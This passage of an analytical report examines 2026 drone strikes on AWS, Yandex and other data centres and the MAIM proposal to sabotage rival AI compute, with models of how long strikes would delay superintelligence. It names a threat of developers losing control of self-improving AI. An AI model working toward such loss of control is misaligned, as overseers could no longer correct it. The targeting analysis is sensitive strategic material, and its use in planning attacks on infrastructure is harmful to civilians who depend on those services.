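Bahrain also lost a second zone, which took the whole region offline. Amazon dates that loss to April, though its customer Alkira, a networking company, was already reporting trouble there on 24 March in *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). On 30 April neither region could support customers' applications, and Amazon had stopped billing for both, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

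The customers recovered much faster. The software company Kong had switched part of its Middle East service to another region by the evening of 2 March, according to its notice *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). Others took longer, and a month after the first strikes the database company MongoDB was still urging customers, in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), to move their systems to other regions instead of waiting for repairs. Amazon had given the same advice in March, and it says most customers in Bahrain had left before the second zone failed.

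In September a Wall Street Journal report, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), found that one damaged site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline. Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones. It was still trying to recover resources in the other two. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". This statement deserves more trust than the early estimates, because a company that sells reliable storage has a strong incentive not to admit such losses.

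Recovery time therefore depends on whether the thing being restored is a customer's operations, the buildings or the data. A prepared customer could resume operations in a day or two by using computers elsewhere. The buildings were out of action for more than six months, and some of the data is permanently lost.

### What Iran wanted

Iranian state television said the attack was meant to highlight the data centres' role in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities", according to The Intercept. The Revolutionary Guard Corps said it chose the Bahrain site because of Amazon's links to American military operations, according to The Free Press Journal's *Amazon Says Some Data From Iran-Damaged AWS Facilities In Bahrain & UAE Is Gone For Good*. Only Iran has claimed that these particular sites were helping its enemies' forces.

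Outside analysts put more weight on political pressure. Camille Lons of the European Council on Foreign Relations told AFP that Iran was attacking its neighbours so that they would press Washington to stop. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, add that Iran used the strikes to punish important American companies and to warn of worse to come.

At first it was unclear whether Iran had aimed at Amazon. Al Eqtisadiah's *كيف أصبحت مراكز البيانات ضحية للحرب؟*, an Arabic article from early in the war, does not settle the question, but it quotes the founder of a data-centre research firm who thought the choice was no coincidence. Iran's later conduct supports his view. On 11 March a semi-official news agency published a list of dozens of regional technology sites it considered suitable targets. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data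 centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets.

Nobody outside the armed forces concerned knows whether the strikes hindered any military operation. DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military used AWS to run the unclassified version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The military did not disclose any effect on its work. If the work could move to another region as Kong's did, any interruption was probably short. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that even cloud providers often cannot tell what a given site supports. An attacker choosing data centres to strike therefore has much less information than Allied analysts had in 1944, when they could read German damage reports from the oil plants.

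There is also no public evidence that the strikes on data centres persuaded the United States and Israel to stop. A ceasefire was in effect by 30 April, but Iran had also been attacking oil refineries, ports and military bases.

The American and Israeli strikes in Tehran did not prevent retaliation either. Holistic Resilience, a non-profit group that tracks air strikes, identified at least two data centres hit there, one of them linked to the Revolutionary Guard. Iranian drones kept hitting Gulf targets for weeks. This is weak evidence that striking data centres fails to prevent retaliation, because nobody has published what the two sites were used for, and they may have had nothing to do with drones or missiles.

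### Investment in the Gulf

Iran had more success making the Gulf look risky. The Emirates had persuaded Washington to let them buy the best American AI chips, and in May 2025 they announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre complex. Officials said OpenAI would be its first tenant and eventually take a fifth of it. Iran has explicitly threatened this campus, known as Stargate UAE.

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had still not signed a lease by September 2026. The same month, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, Reuters reported that the Emirates were revising the plan and considering whether to split the complex among several places or put parts of it underground behind blast-resistant walls. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian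 Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that insurance for such sites has also become more expensive.

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute argued in May, in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (2026), that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about the Emirates' plans. In July he argued against proposals to move AI work out of the region. He was right that the Gulf's ambitions survived. The Emirates are redesigning their project rather than cancelling it, and Vogt and Kollars report that Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to sites that will use several gigawatts. But the redesign and an unsigned lease do look like hesitation, although the lease may also have stalled for other reasons, since deals of this size often run late without a war.

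Iran could renew this pressure cheaply, because the drones cost tens of thousands of dollars each, while the investments they threaten can run to tens of billions. In October its security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that serve them would be targets if fighting resumed. Investors have to consider strikes over the whole life of a building, so a ceasefire removes only part of the risk.

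### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres repeatedly in September 2026. *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology news site CNews, names seven data and telecommunications centres, most of them in Kyiv, that Russian forces hit that month and in early October. It also lists the offices of a mobile operator among the targets. The Russian Defence Ministry claimed that the sites processed intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, gave them fast internet connections or carried the Ukrainian security services' foreign communications. These are the claims of one side in the war, and several of the sites belonged to ordinary businesses such as a bank and a phone company. Russia also called the campaign a "mandatory digital detox", which suggests that it was at least partly meant to disrupt civilian life.

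The known effects were modest. CNews reports problems at several Ukrainian internet and hosting providers after the late September strikes. It gives no repair times, and Ukraine has little reason to publish them, since doing so would help Russia.

President Zelensky has said that Russia's strikes achieved less than Ukraine's because Ukraine's digital services are less centralised, according to the Ukrainian article *Удари по російських дата-центрах* (LB.ua, 2026). He is an interested party, but the events of October support his claim that Russia's services are more centralised.

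### The strikes on Yandex

Yandex runs Russia's main search engine, a taxi and food-delivery business, a payment service and a large cloud platform. Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres within four days. The first strike shut down a site at Sasovo, south-east of Moscow, on the night of 7–8 October. On 9 October drones hit the company's largest site, a 63-megawatt data centre at Kaluga. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, Russian state media admitted that several sections were out of service. A third strike closed a site in Vladimir on 11 October.

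Many of the organisations that lost service were Yandex's customers, including banks, shops, news sites and classified-advertising platforms that had rented its computers. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* explains that too much of the Russian market depended on one company, and that Yandex had not considered drones when designing its data centres. The company had regularly practised shutting down one of its six large sites and moving the work to the other five, but Ukraine had now hit three, and two of them had closed completely.

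A simple calculation shows why practising for one loss was not enough. Suppose a company has n equal sites and just enough spare capacity to manage without one of them. If it loses k sites, the others can carry

(n − k) / (n − 1)

of the normal load. With six sites, losing one costs nothing, losing two leaves 80 per cent and losing three leaves 60 per cent. With three sites, like the AWS zones in the Emirates, losing two leaves only half. Real sites differ in size, and work can't always move because the data it needs may be in the closed building, so these figures are probably too favourable. But they fit what happened to Yandex, whose cloud platform went into emergency mode after the third strike. An industry analyst took this to mean that it had run out of spare capacity.

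On 11 October, Yandex said that search, maps, taxis and mail were returning with some functions missing and that its payment service was still not working properly, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). *После атак на дата-центры «Яндекс» восстановил все сервисы* (2026) reports that by 30 October the company said the main functions of every service were available again. On 10 November, it announced that cloud customers could reach 97.16 per cent of their data and that the remaining 2.84 per cent was lost. It blamed badly damaged equipment and the lack of backups, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. By 2 December, users could again reach 99.99 per cent of the files on its consumer storage service, according to Vedomosti's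 *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

Yandex's main services came back in about three weeks. This is consistent with Meduza's expectation that a full recovery would take months, because Yandex restored much of its service by moving it to other sites, as Amazon's customers had done. Russia's digital ministry had helped it find reserve sites for its most important systems. Yandex's announcements of restored services do not show that it has repaired the damaged buildings.

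The following week Ukraine also hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. Counts of the October strikes differ. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* counts about five data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and VK, an internet company. LB.ua counts six of the three companies' twelve large sites, and another TechRadar article says the Federal Tax Service was also hit. LB.ua also mentions faults in GigaChat, Sberbank's AI model. If the bank's site really was unfinished, those faults probably had another cause, and the strike reduced Sberbank's future capacity more than its current service.

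### Chips that Russia could not easily replace

Sanctions should make a data centre harder to replace in Russia than elsewhere. Yandex's three supercomputers use Nvidia A100s, American-designed AI chips that Russia cannot buy openly. According to LB.ua, buying advanced chips through third countries takes longer and costs several times as much. Martin concluded in October that the strikes would probably set back Russian AI because the supercomputers were in the data centres that Ukraine had hit.

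But the chips may have survived, as machine tools at Schweinfurt often did when the buildings around them were destroyed. Yandex said that the supercomputers in two of the sites were undamaged and that it had moved them elsewhere, according to 24 Chasa's *"Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. TechRadar places two of the machines at Sasovo and the third in Vladimir, so this would account for all three. Yandex has an obvious interest in denying such a loss, and nobody independent seems to have confirmed its statement. Still, Martin was reasoning from the machines' locations and offered no evidence that they had been hit.

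Even a total loss would have been small by world standards. The three supercomputers have a combined peak speed of about 70 petaflops, or 70 thousand trillion calculations a second. An A100 chip performs nearly 20 trillion by the usual supercomputer measure, so the three machines probably contain fewer than 4,000 of them. Vogt and Kollars write that training an AI model can take more than 100,000 chips. Russia was also already behind the United States and China, by as much as three to five years according to an estimate from a university close to the Kremlin.

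For Russia, though, a few thousand chips may be a large share of its total. If drones had destroyed them, recovery time would have depended more on smugglers and intermediaries than on builders. Yandex clearly lost storage equipment and, for a while, the power, cooling and space that its chips needed.

Amazon's experience suggests that access to chips does not guarantee quick repairs either. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*), so it could surely have afforded to re-equip three damaged sites. It may have been reluctant to install expensive machines where drones could hit them again, especially since most of its customers had already moved.

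### Spare capacity and new protection in Russia

The strikes used up much of Russia's spare computing capacity. Moscow had only about 50 megawatts of unused data-centre capacity in November, less than the rated capacity of the Kaluga site alone, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions*. Industry sources estimated that customers were already using nearly 90 per cent of the country's cloud resources.

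President Putin responded by ordering private data centres to set aside 10 per cent of their capacity for possible government use. Owners can keep using this reserve until a government commission asks for it, and then have 24 hours to hand it over. If the estimate of 90 per cent is right, the decree covers roughly all of the country's spare capacity. It also lets the government decide who goes without, so Russian shops and taxi firms could now lose computing before the army does, much as German farms lost nitrogen before the explosives factories did. That would delay any military effect of further strikes.

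Yandex has begun to spread its work across more sites in different regions. It has opened a new availability zone at an undisclosed location, as Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports, and it now backs up new customers' virtual machines by default. It has also changed its user agreement to exclude liability for the effects of drone or missile attacks. Rostelecom, the state-controlled telephone company, is working with the armed forces to protect its sites.

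Other Russian companies are looking abroad. A vice president at the cloud company ITGlobal.com said in November that interest in data centres in Kazakhstan had risen sharply, and two industry sources said that some firms had already started moving work out of Russia. Belarus is another candidate. Most seem to want a backup site rather than to leave altogether. But a backup in a neutral country is much harder for Ukraine to attack, as Swedish ball-bearing factories were for the Americans.

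### Whether the strikes affected the war

Martin describes the October attacks as retaliation for Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centres. LB.ua claims that Russian data centres coordinate military supplies, process intelligence and carry communications, and that destroying servers has caused serious disorder behind the front. It gives no example of a delayed shipment or a cancelled operation, and only the Ukrainian side makes these claims. They could be partly true, since companies of every kind rented Yandex's computers, and some of them presumably supply the army.

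Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of bots spreading Russian propaganda on social media. LB.ua cites a Ukrainian research group that recorded less activity from bot networks spreading messages against mobilisation and for peace at any price.

Cloudflare, an American company that handles a large share of web traffic, checked part of this by studying two Yandex networks. On the search engine's network, almost all the missing traffic came from programs that index web pages. Traffic from the cloud platform's network was more mixed and had included scans for security weaknesses and requests that looked like attempted attacks, so some hostile activity may have stopped for a time. But Cloudflare's analysis showed that a fall in traffic from a network does not mean that influence operations have ended. Anyone running bots from rented computers could have rented others,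 as Yandex's legitimate customers did.

The attacks did not stop either side from striking again. Ukraine could still send drones deep into Russia after Russia spent September hitting Ukrainian data centres. On the night of 2 December, almost two months after the first strike on Yandex, Russian drones hit a data centre in Dnipro, Ukraine. The Defence Ministry said the centre had been processing intelligence and satellite images for the Ukrainian army.

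## Proposals to strike a rival's AI compute, and the delay they would buy

The data centres attacked in 2026 mostly ran ordinary cloud services, and the wars had begun for other reasons. Some policy analysts, however, have proposed attacking data centres to stop a rival from developing AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called in TIME for an international ban on the most advanced AI development, with signatories willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Two years later Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that rival states would threaten to sabotage one another's data centres even without an agreement, and called the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

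### The argument for MAIM

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. In "Superintelligence Strategy", Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state with sole control of it could invent new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Rivals could not rely on its promises, because nobody could enforce them afterwards. They would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected this would hesitate to begin. The paper claims that the major powers are already in roughly this position and recommends ways to make it more stable.

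The three authors most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A small lead could then quickly become a decisive one, or the developers could lose control of the systems.

The threatened responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two reasons for escalating gradually. The other side gets chances to back down, and the attacker can find out whether a milder measure is enough.

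MAIM also depends on sabotage being easier than defence. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Security at most AI companies is weak against a capable state's spies, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to keep up with its competitors. These are good reasons to believe a state could interrupt a rival's project, but they don't show how long the interruption would last.

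*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), which announced the paper, calls on states to track advanced chips and keep model weights away from terrorists. But *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that the scheme needs security good enough to keep models from terrorists, yet poor enough for rival states to watch and sabotage each other's work. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, accepts that a government that prefers MAIM to a race should therefore not adopt the strictest cybersecurity, because rivals who can spy and hack have less need of missiles. Few governments would knowingly accept this, especially since a rival that can get in to sabotage a model may also be able to steal it.

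The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, but the resemblance is loose. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works by pre-emption and does not depend on retaliation, and they compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. An earlier essay setting out the proposal, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, said that a rival's destabilising project must "provoke retaliation". The later wording is clearer, but it makes the threat depend more on whether sabotage works, because pre-emption has to stop the project itself rather than just hit something the rival values.

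### Seeing the danger in time

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI has no red line as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A developer can add computing power and automate its research a little at a time, so a rival never sees an obvious moment to act. Future projects may also be hidden underground or spread over many sites.

MIRI adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, so a rival cannot easily tell a commercial product from a threat. Even developers often cannot predict what their next model will do, and its abilities can improve considerably after training. A foreign government would have to rely on spies to judge all this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise concludes that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM paper acknowledges.

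Hendrycks has proposed the intelligence recursion itself as a red line. MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. It also considers the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise red lines. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney similarly says that Russia is deterred even though it does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one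 down.

These examples are a better reply to the complaint about vagueness than to the complaint about visibility. A government knows that something has happened when its power grid fails or a jet enters its airspace, even if it has not decided how to respond, but it may not know that a rival's laboratory has automated its research.

### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Another objection applies even if states can see everything. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they argue that halting a programme would carry "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack. The state would lose its programme either way, so it might as well continue and hope it isn't attacked.

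A small calculation, for illustration only, shows how strong this objection is. Suppose a project costs K and is worth V if it succeeds, and that sabotage stops it for good with probability p. A state that gives up spends nothing and gains nothing, while a state that continues can expect

(1 − p)V − K

The threat deters a state only if p, the chance that sabotage works, is greater than 1 − K / V, where K is the cost of the attempt and V is the value of success. If success is worth ten times the cost, sabotage has to work more than 90 per cent of the time, and if it is worth a hundred times the cost, more than 99 per cent. MAIM's premise is that the prize is close to world domination, which makes V enormous and the required success rate for sabotage almost impossible to reach. That rate would be lower if the state's leaders feared a wider war or disliked taking risks.

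MIRI doubts that sabotage could come close. Developers who notice interference with a training run can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the war games its essay describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed both sides down. MIRI acknowledges that the games are a limited sample. It concludes that an effective threat would have to include punishment, such as attacks on assets unconnected with AI, which would be much more dangerous than sabotaging the project alone.

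Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats tied to an intelligence recursion would push the state towards less risky methods. It would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They do not think a state would persist under these conditions. If it did, MAIM would have slowed the project and clarified the conflict, but it would not have prevented the project or the conflict.

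The attacker also has reasons to hesitate. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and a missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack. Governments also regard firing missiles at another country's data centres as an outrage, whereas they see training an AI model as normal business.

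Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change. They regard a bid for total dominance through AI as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence, and they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say, fairly, that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. The comparison with 1930 is less persuasive, because governments accepted nuclear deterrence only after seeing what atomic bombs did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and they may have to decide about superintelligence without a similar demonstration.

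Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage and, if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that the doubt is spread fairly evenly over the three steps.

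Steps short of force may also become less useful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) suggests that large, state-backed projects will have much better security than today's companies, and that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage less and less feasible. An attacker would then have to choose between giving up and using force.

### A model of strikes on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long the use of force would delay a rival's AI development. It starts with the compute needed to reach a given level of AI, such as superintelligence, and calculates when the United States or China would have that much. It then removes some of the compute and recalculates the date, taking the difference between the two dates as the delay. Delaney, a critic of MAIM, mentored the model's author, and Khoja, one of MAIM's defenders, reviewed the work.

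The model measures effective compute, which combines the number and speed of the chips with the efficiency of the software. If a new training method needs half as many calculations for the same result, every chip counts double. Growth in the world's chips comes from a forecast by Romeo Dean, and each country's share comes mainly from data collected by the research group Epoch AI. China starts with about 14 per cent of the world total. The author lowers this to 9 per cent by the time of the attack, assuming that the United States restricts imports, smuggling and remote access. Software progress comes from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which progress depends partly on compute because researchers need chips to test their ideas.

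The strikes come in three sizes, the smallest of which has two versions:

| Strike | What it destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres | 50–90% of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply | Most new production for years | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but little effect if late |
| Medium | Data centres and chip supply together | Peak delay not much longer, but still useful later on |
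| Maximal | As medium, plus 90% of new compute every month | The longest delay |

The model's results suggest that a strike would delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No modeled strike in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. A delay of several years would also require hitting several dozen sites in a nuclear power's territory, so the attacker could not present the strikes as a limited operation.

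### Why the effect of one strike fades

Destroying 90 per cent of a country's AI compute would achieve surprisingly little, because compute has been growing exponentially and most of what the country will have in two years has not been built yet.

The following calculation is an illustration and much simpler than the model. Suppose a country's compute doubles every d months. An attack destroys a fraction f of it once, and the country goes on adding new compute exactly as planned. After t months, it has a fraction

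1 − f·2^(−t/d)

of what it would have had. It is therefore at a level that it would otherwise have reached earlier, and its lag in months is

−d·log2(1 − f·2^(−t/d))

Recent estimates of growth in AI compute put d at roughly seven to ten months. With f = 0.9, the lag is:

| Time since the attack | Lag | If d is 7 months | If d is 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3d | 23 months | 33 months |
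| One doubling | 0.86d | 6 months | 9 months |
| Two doublings | 0.37d | 3 months | 4 months |
| Three doublings | 0.17d | 1 month | 2 months |

Even the first row overstates the damage. A country returned to its compute level of 23 months ago does not need 23 months to recover, because it now adds far more compute each month than it did then. It regains its old level after 0.93d, or between six and a half and just over nine months. One strike therefore delays any amount of compute by less than one doubling time, and it delays amounts due later by even less.

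If the attacker also destroys 90 per cent of everything the country adds, the country always has a tenth of the compute it planned, and its lag stays at 3.3d for as long as the attacks continue. The attacker therefore has to keep striking, as the Allies did with the German oil plants. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the viability of repeated sabotage among the open questions about any such regime. The Allies could keep bombing Leuna because they were already fighting a total war and controlled the air, but a state that had hoped to avoid war with a nuclear power would have to attack it every month for years.

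Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* supports the size of this effect with a rough estimate that a tenfold advantage in compute equals a lead of one to two years. The illustration gives about two to three years, but it counts only chips. If software efficiency doubled as quickly as compute, effective compute would double in half the time and the lag would halve to 12 to 17 months. But a country left with a tenth of its chips could run fewer experiments, so its software would probably improve more slowly.

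### Concentrating what survives

The attacked government can also take chips from other users. In the model, it gives the leading AI company 90 per cent of the surviving compute and of any built later, and the company uses its whole share for research. This reallocation nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike. After a lighter attack on chip supply alone, the leading company can end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

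An attack that destroyed 80 per cent of a country's compute could still leave its leading company with slightly more for research than it had before. Suppose the company had a quarter of the national total before the attack. The model assumes that such a company used 37 per cent of its compute to serve customers, which left about 16 per cent of the national total for its research. After the attack, 20 per cent of the original total remains, and nine-tenths of that, or 18 per cent of the original total, goes to the company's research. An attacker would have to destroy more than about 82 per cent of the country's compute to leave the company with less for research than it had before.

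A government would struggle to hand over compute as quickly as the model assumes. Chips scattered across buildings would have to be moved together to form a single training cluster, which would take time and create a new target. Shops, banks and hospitals would lose the computing they rely on. Even in wartime, Russia's reserve after the Yandex strikes covers only 10 per cent of private data-centre capacity.

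China might gain less from concentrating its compute after an attack because it may already have done so. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* predicts that China will build clusters of 100,000 or more chips so that at least one of its laboratories can nearly match American ones. This would leave other companies with fewer spare chips and put more of the country's compute in places an attacker could find.

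### Attacking the supply of chips

The model's author estimates that losing the few factories that make and package the most advanced chips would cut new compute by more than 90 per cent for years, although installed chips would keep running.

The effect of a strike depends on how much more compute the rival needs. Suppose the rival's compute doubles every seven months until an attack stops all new supplies. If the rival was 21 months from its goal, it needs eight times as much compute as it has, and it can make up only part of the difference by taking compute from other users and improving its software. If it was three months away, it needs about a third more, which a determined government could probably find.

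Chip production is therefore the better target early on, when nobody has seen a dangerous system and the case for war is weakest. By the time a rival's models are clearly alarming, it may already have most of the chips it needs, so the attacker would have to strike data centres instead. Those strikes have the most effect just before the rival reaches its goal, but that effect soon fades. Attacking chip production and data centres at once avoids some of this trade-off, because a country that has lost most of its installed chips badly needs new ones.

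MIRI proposes drawing red lines early for a different reason. Outsiders can monitor chip factories and large concentrations of compute far more easily than a model's abilities. But early red lines would require states to give up some benefits of advanced AI based on a prediction. MIRI would prefer to stop such development altogether, whereas MAIM is meant to interfere only with the most dangerous projects.

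China would also harm its own AI programme by attacking Taiwan's chip factories. The factories mainly supply American companies, but China relies heavily on American-designed chips that it imports or smuggles. The model's author considers a pre-emptive Chinese strike almost infeasible, because China would have to hit more targets than the United States would, at long range and with less suitable forces. This is a serious problem for MAIM because the United States leads in AI, so China has more reason to use sabotage but appears less able to carry out physical attacks.

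### How far to trust the estimate

The model may understate how effective attacks would be, because it assumes that the attacked country keeps building at the planned pace. The paper concedes that investors and insurers would be reluctant to pay for new data centers that could also be attacked. Events in the Gulf support this: in 2026, the Emirates began to reconsider their largest project after fairly limited strikes. A government could pay instead, but it would have to do so during a crisis, and perhaps during a war that also disrupted electricity and trade.

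The model also assumes that the attack succeeds. It subtracts a percentage of compute without accounting for how many sites the attacker must hit or whether the chips inside are destroyed. Most machine tools at Schweinfurt survived the attacks on their buildings, and Yandex's supercomputers reportedly did too, so a strike planned to destroy 90 per cent of a country's chips could easily destroy far fewer.

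The largest uncertainty is probably software progress. The three-year ceiling depends on AI systems speeding up AI research so much that better software soon makes up for missing chips. If that does not happen, or if such research needs far more compute for experiments than in the model, an attack could delay AI for longer. But then superintelligence would also be further away even without an attack, so there would be less reason to attack.

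The range of one to five years is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The finding that the effect of a single strike fades quickly is more reliable, because it depends only on fast growth, not on the model's assumptions about superintelligence.

### What the time would be worth

A few years' delay might be enough for MAIM's purposes. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to prevent a destabilising project "for some years", until states can agree on something they can verify. *Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is more likely to slow progress than to stop it permanently, partly because some advances do not depend on large clusters in known places.

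But Hendrycks and Khoja are hoping for years in which the threat works and nobody has to carry it out. After an actual strike, the attacked state would have good reason to hide its projects, put them under military control and hurry, and it would be less likely to treat the attacker generously if it won. Safety researchers would have more time, but they might be working in secret programmes whose leaders cared most about speed, so two years gained by a strike could be worth less than six months gained by agreement.

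RAND researchers have proposed alternatives that don't rely on sabotage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favours mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, regardless of which country is ahead. Their advice conflicts with MAIM, under which states would leave their AI projects vulnerable. A country could follow Frelinger and Mueller's advice without knowing how close its rival was to superintelligence, but the race would continue.

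## How AI compute compares with wartime industry as a target

AI compute does not closely resemble any one industry that the Allies bombed. It is about as concentrated as German electricity was. Its spare capacity would come mostly from less important users, who could give up their share as German farms gave up nitrogen. China depends on imported chips much as Japan depended on imported ore. Each of these comparisons has limits, mainly because chips last for years and a model's weights are a file that anyone with access can copy.

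### Concentration

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. German electricity was about as concentrated, with 45 plants holding almost 40 per cent of capacity, while 54 sites produced nearly all Axis oil.

Epoch AI finds sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images, so it could have missed some large ones. If it did, the world's 86 largest sites hold more than 44 per cent. But much of the rest is probably in smaller buildings that an outsider would struggle to identify.

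Researchers count AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI estimates that in late November 2026 the largest site had about 1.5 million and the five largest together about 4.9 million. The world total is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, and suggests that the total would roughly triple in 2026. On that basis, the largest site has about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute and the five largest have 8 to 10 per cent. By comparison, the Leuna plant alone made about a sixth of Germany's synthetic oil.

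The largest site's share of the world's AI compute is hardly changing, even though much bigger sites are planned. Epoch AI lists one due in January 2028 with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. The record for a single site has been doubling every seven months, but the world total is tripling each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months.

A single developer can be much more exposed than a country. At the end of 2025, Anthropic probably had a little over 1 million H100-equivalents, about half of them on one campus, and xAI had most of its compute at two sites. An attacker trying to stop one company's project would have far fewer targets than one trying to reduce a whole country's compute. After an attack, the company could look for other computers to use, so the amount of spare compute elsewhere is at least as important as how concentrated the company's own compute is.

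### Spare capacity

German aircraft makers could replace the output of bombed factories by adding a second shift, but data centres already run day and night. Their average power use is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, with the gap due to idle time and maintenance. Rental prices for AI chips also rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, which suggests that few chips were going unused.

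The cushion is therefore mostly compute used for less important work. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, cloud customers' software and the systems that select advertisements and social media posts. The leading developers also use much of their share to serve paying customers.

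A government could take over this compute more easily than Germany could convert a factory. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic. A government at war could presumably order the same kind of transfer. A few orders would cover most of the world's AI compute, since the five largest cloud companies owned 71 per cent of it in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Concentrated ownership helps an attacker less, because each company spreads its chips over many sites.

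The share of AI compute used for unimportant work may be shrinking, however. As an illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and about 80 per cent after five. A government would then have much less unimportant work to displace. Displacing paying customers would also reduce the revenue that helps fund the next data centres.

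### Substitutes at home and abroad

Developers can make up for missing chips with better software, as German engineers made up for missing bearings by redesigning machines to use fewer. An attack can slow the search for better methods, but researchers would still know the existing ones.

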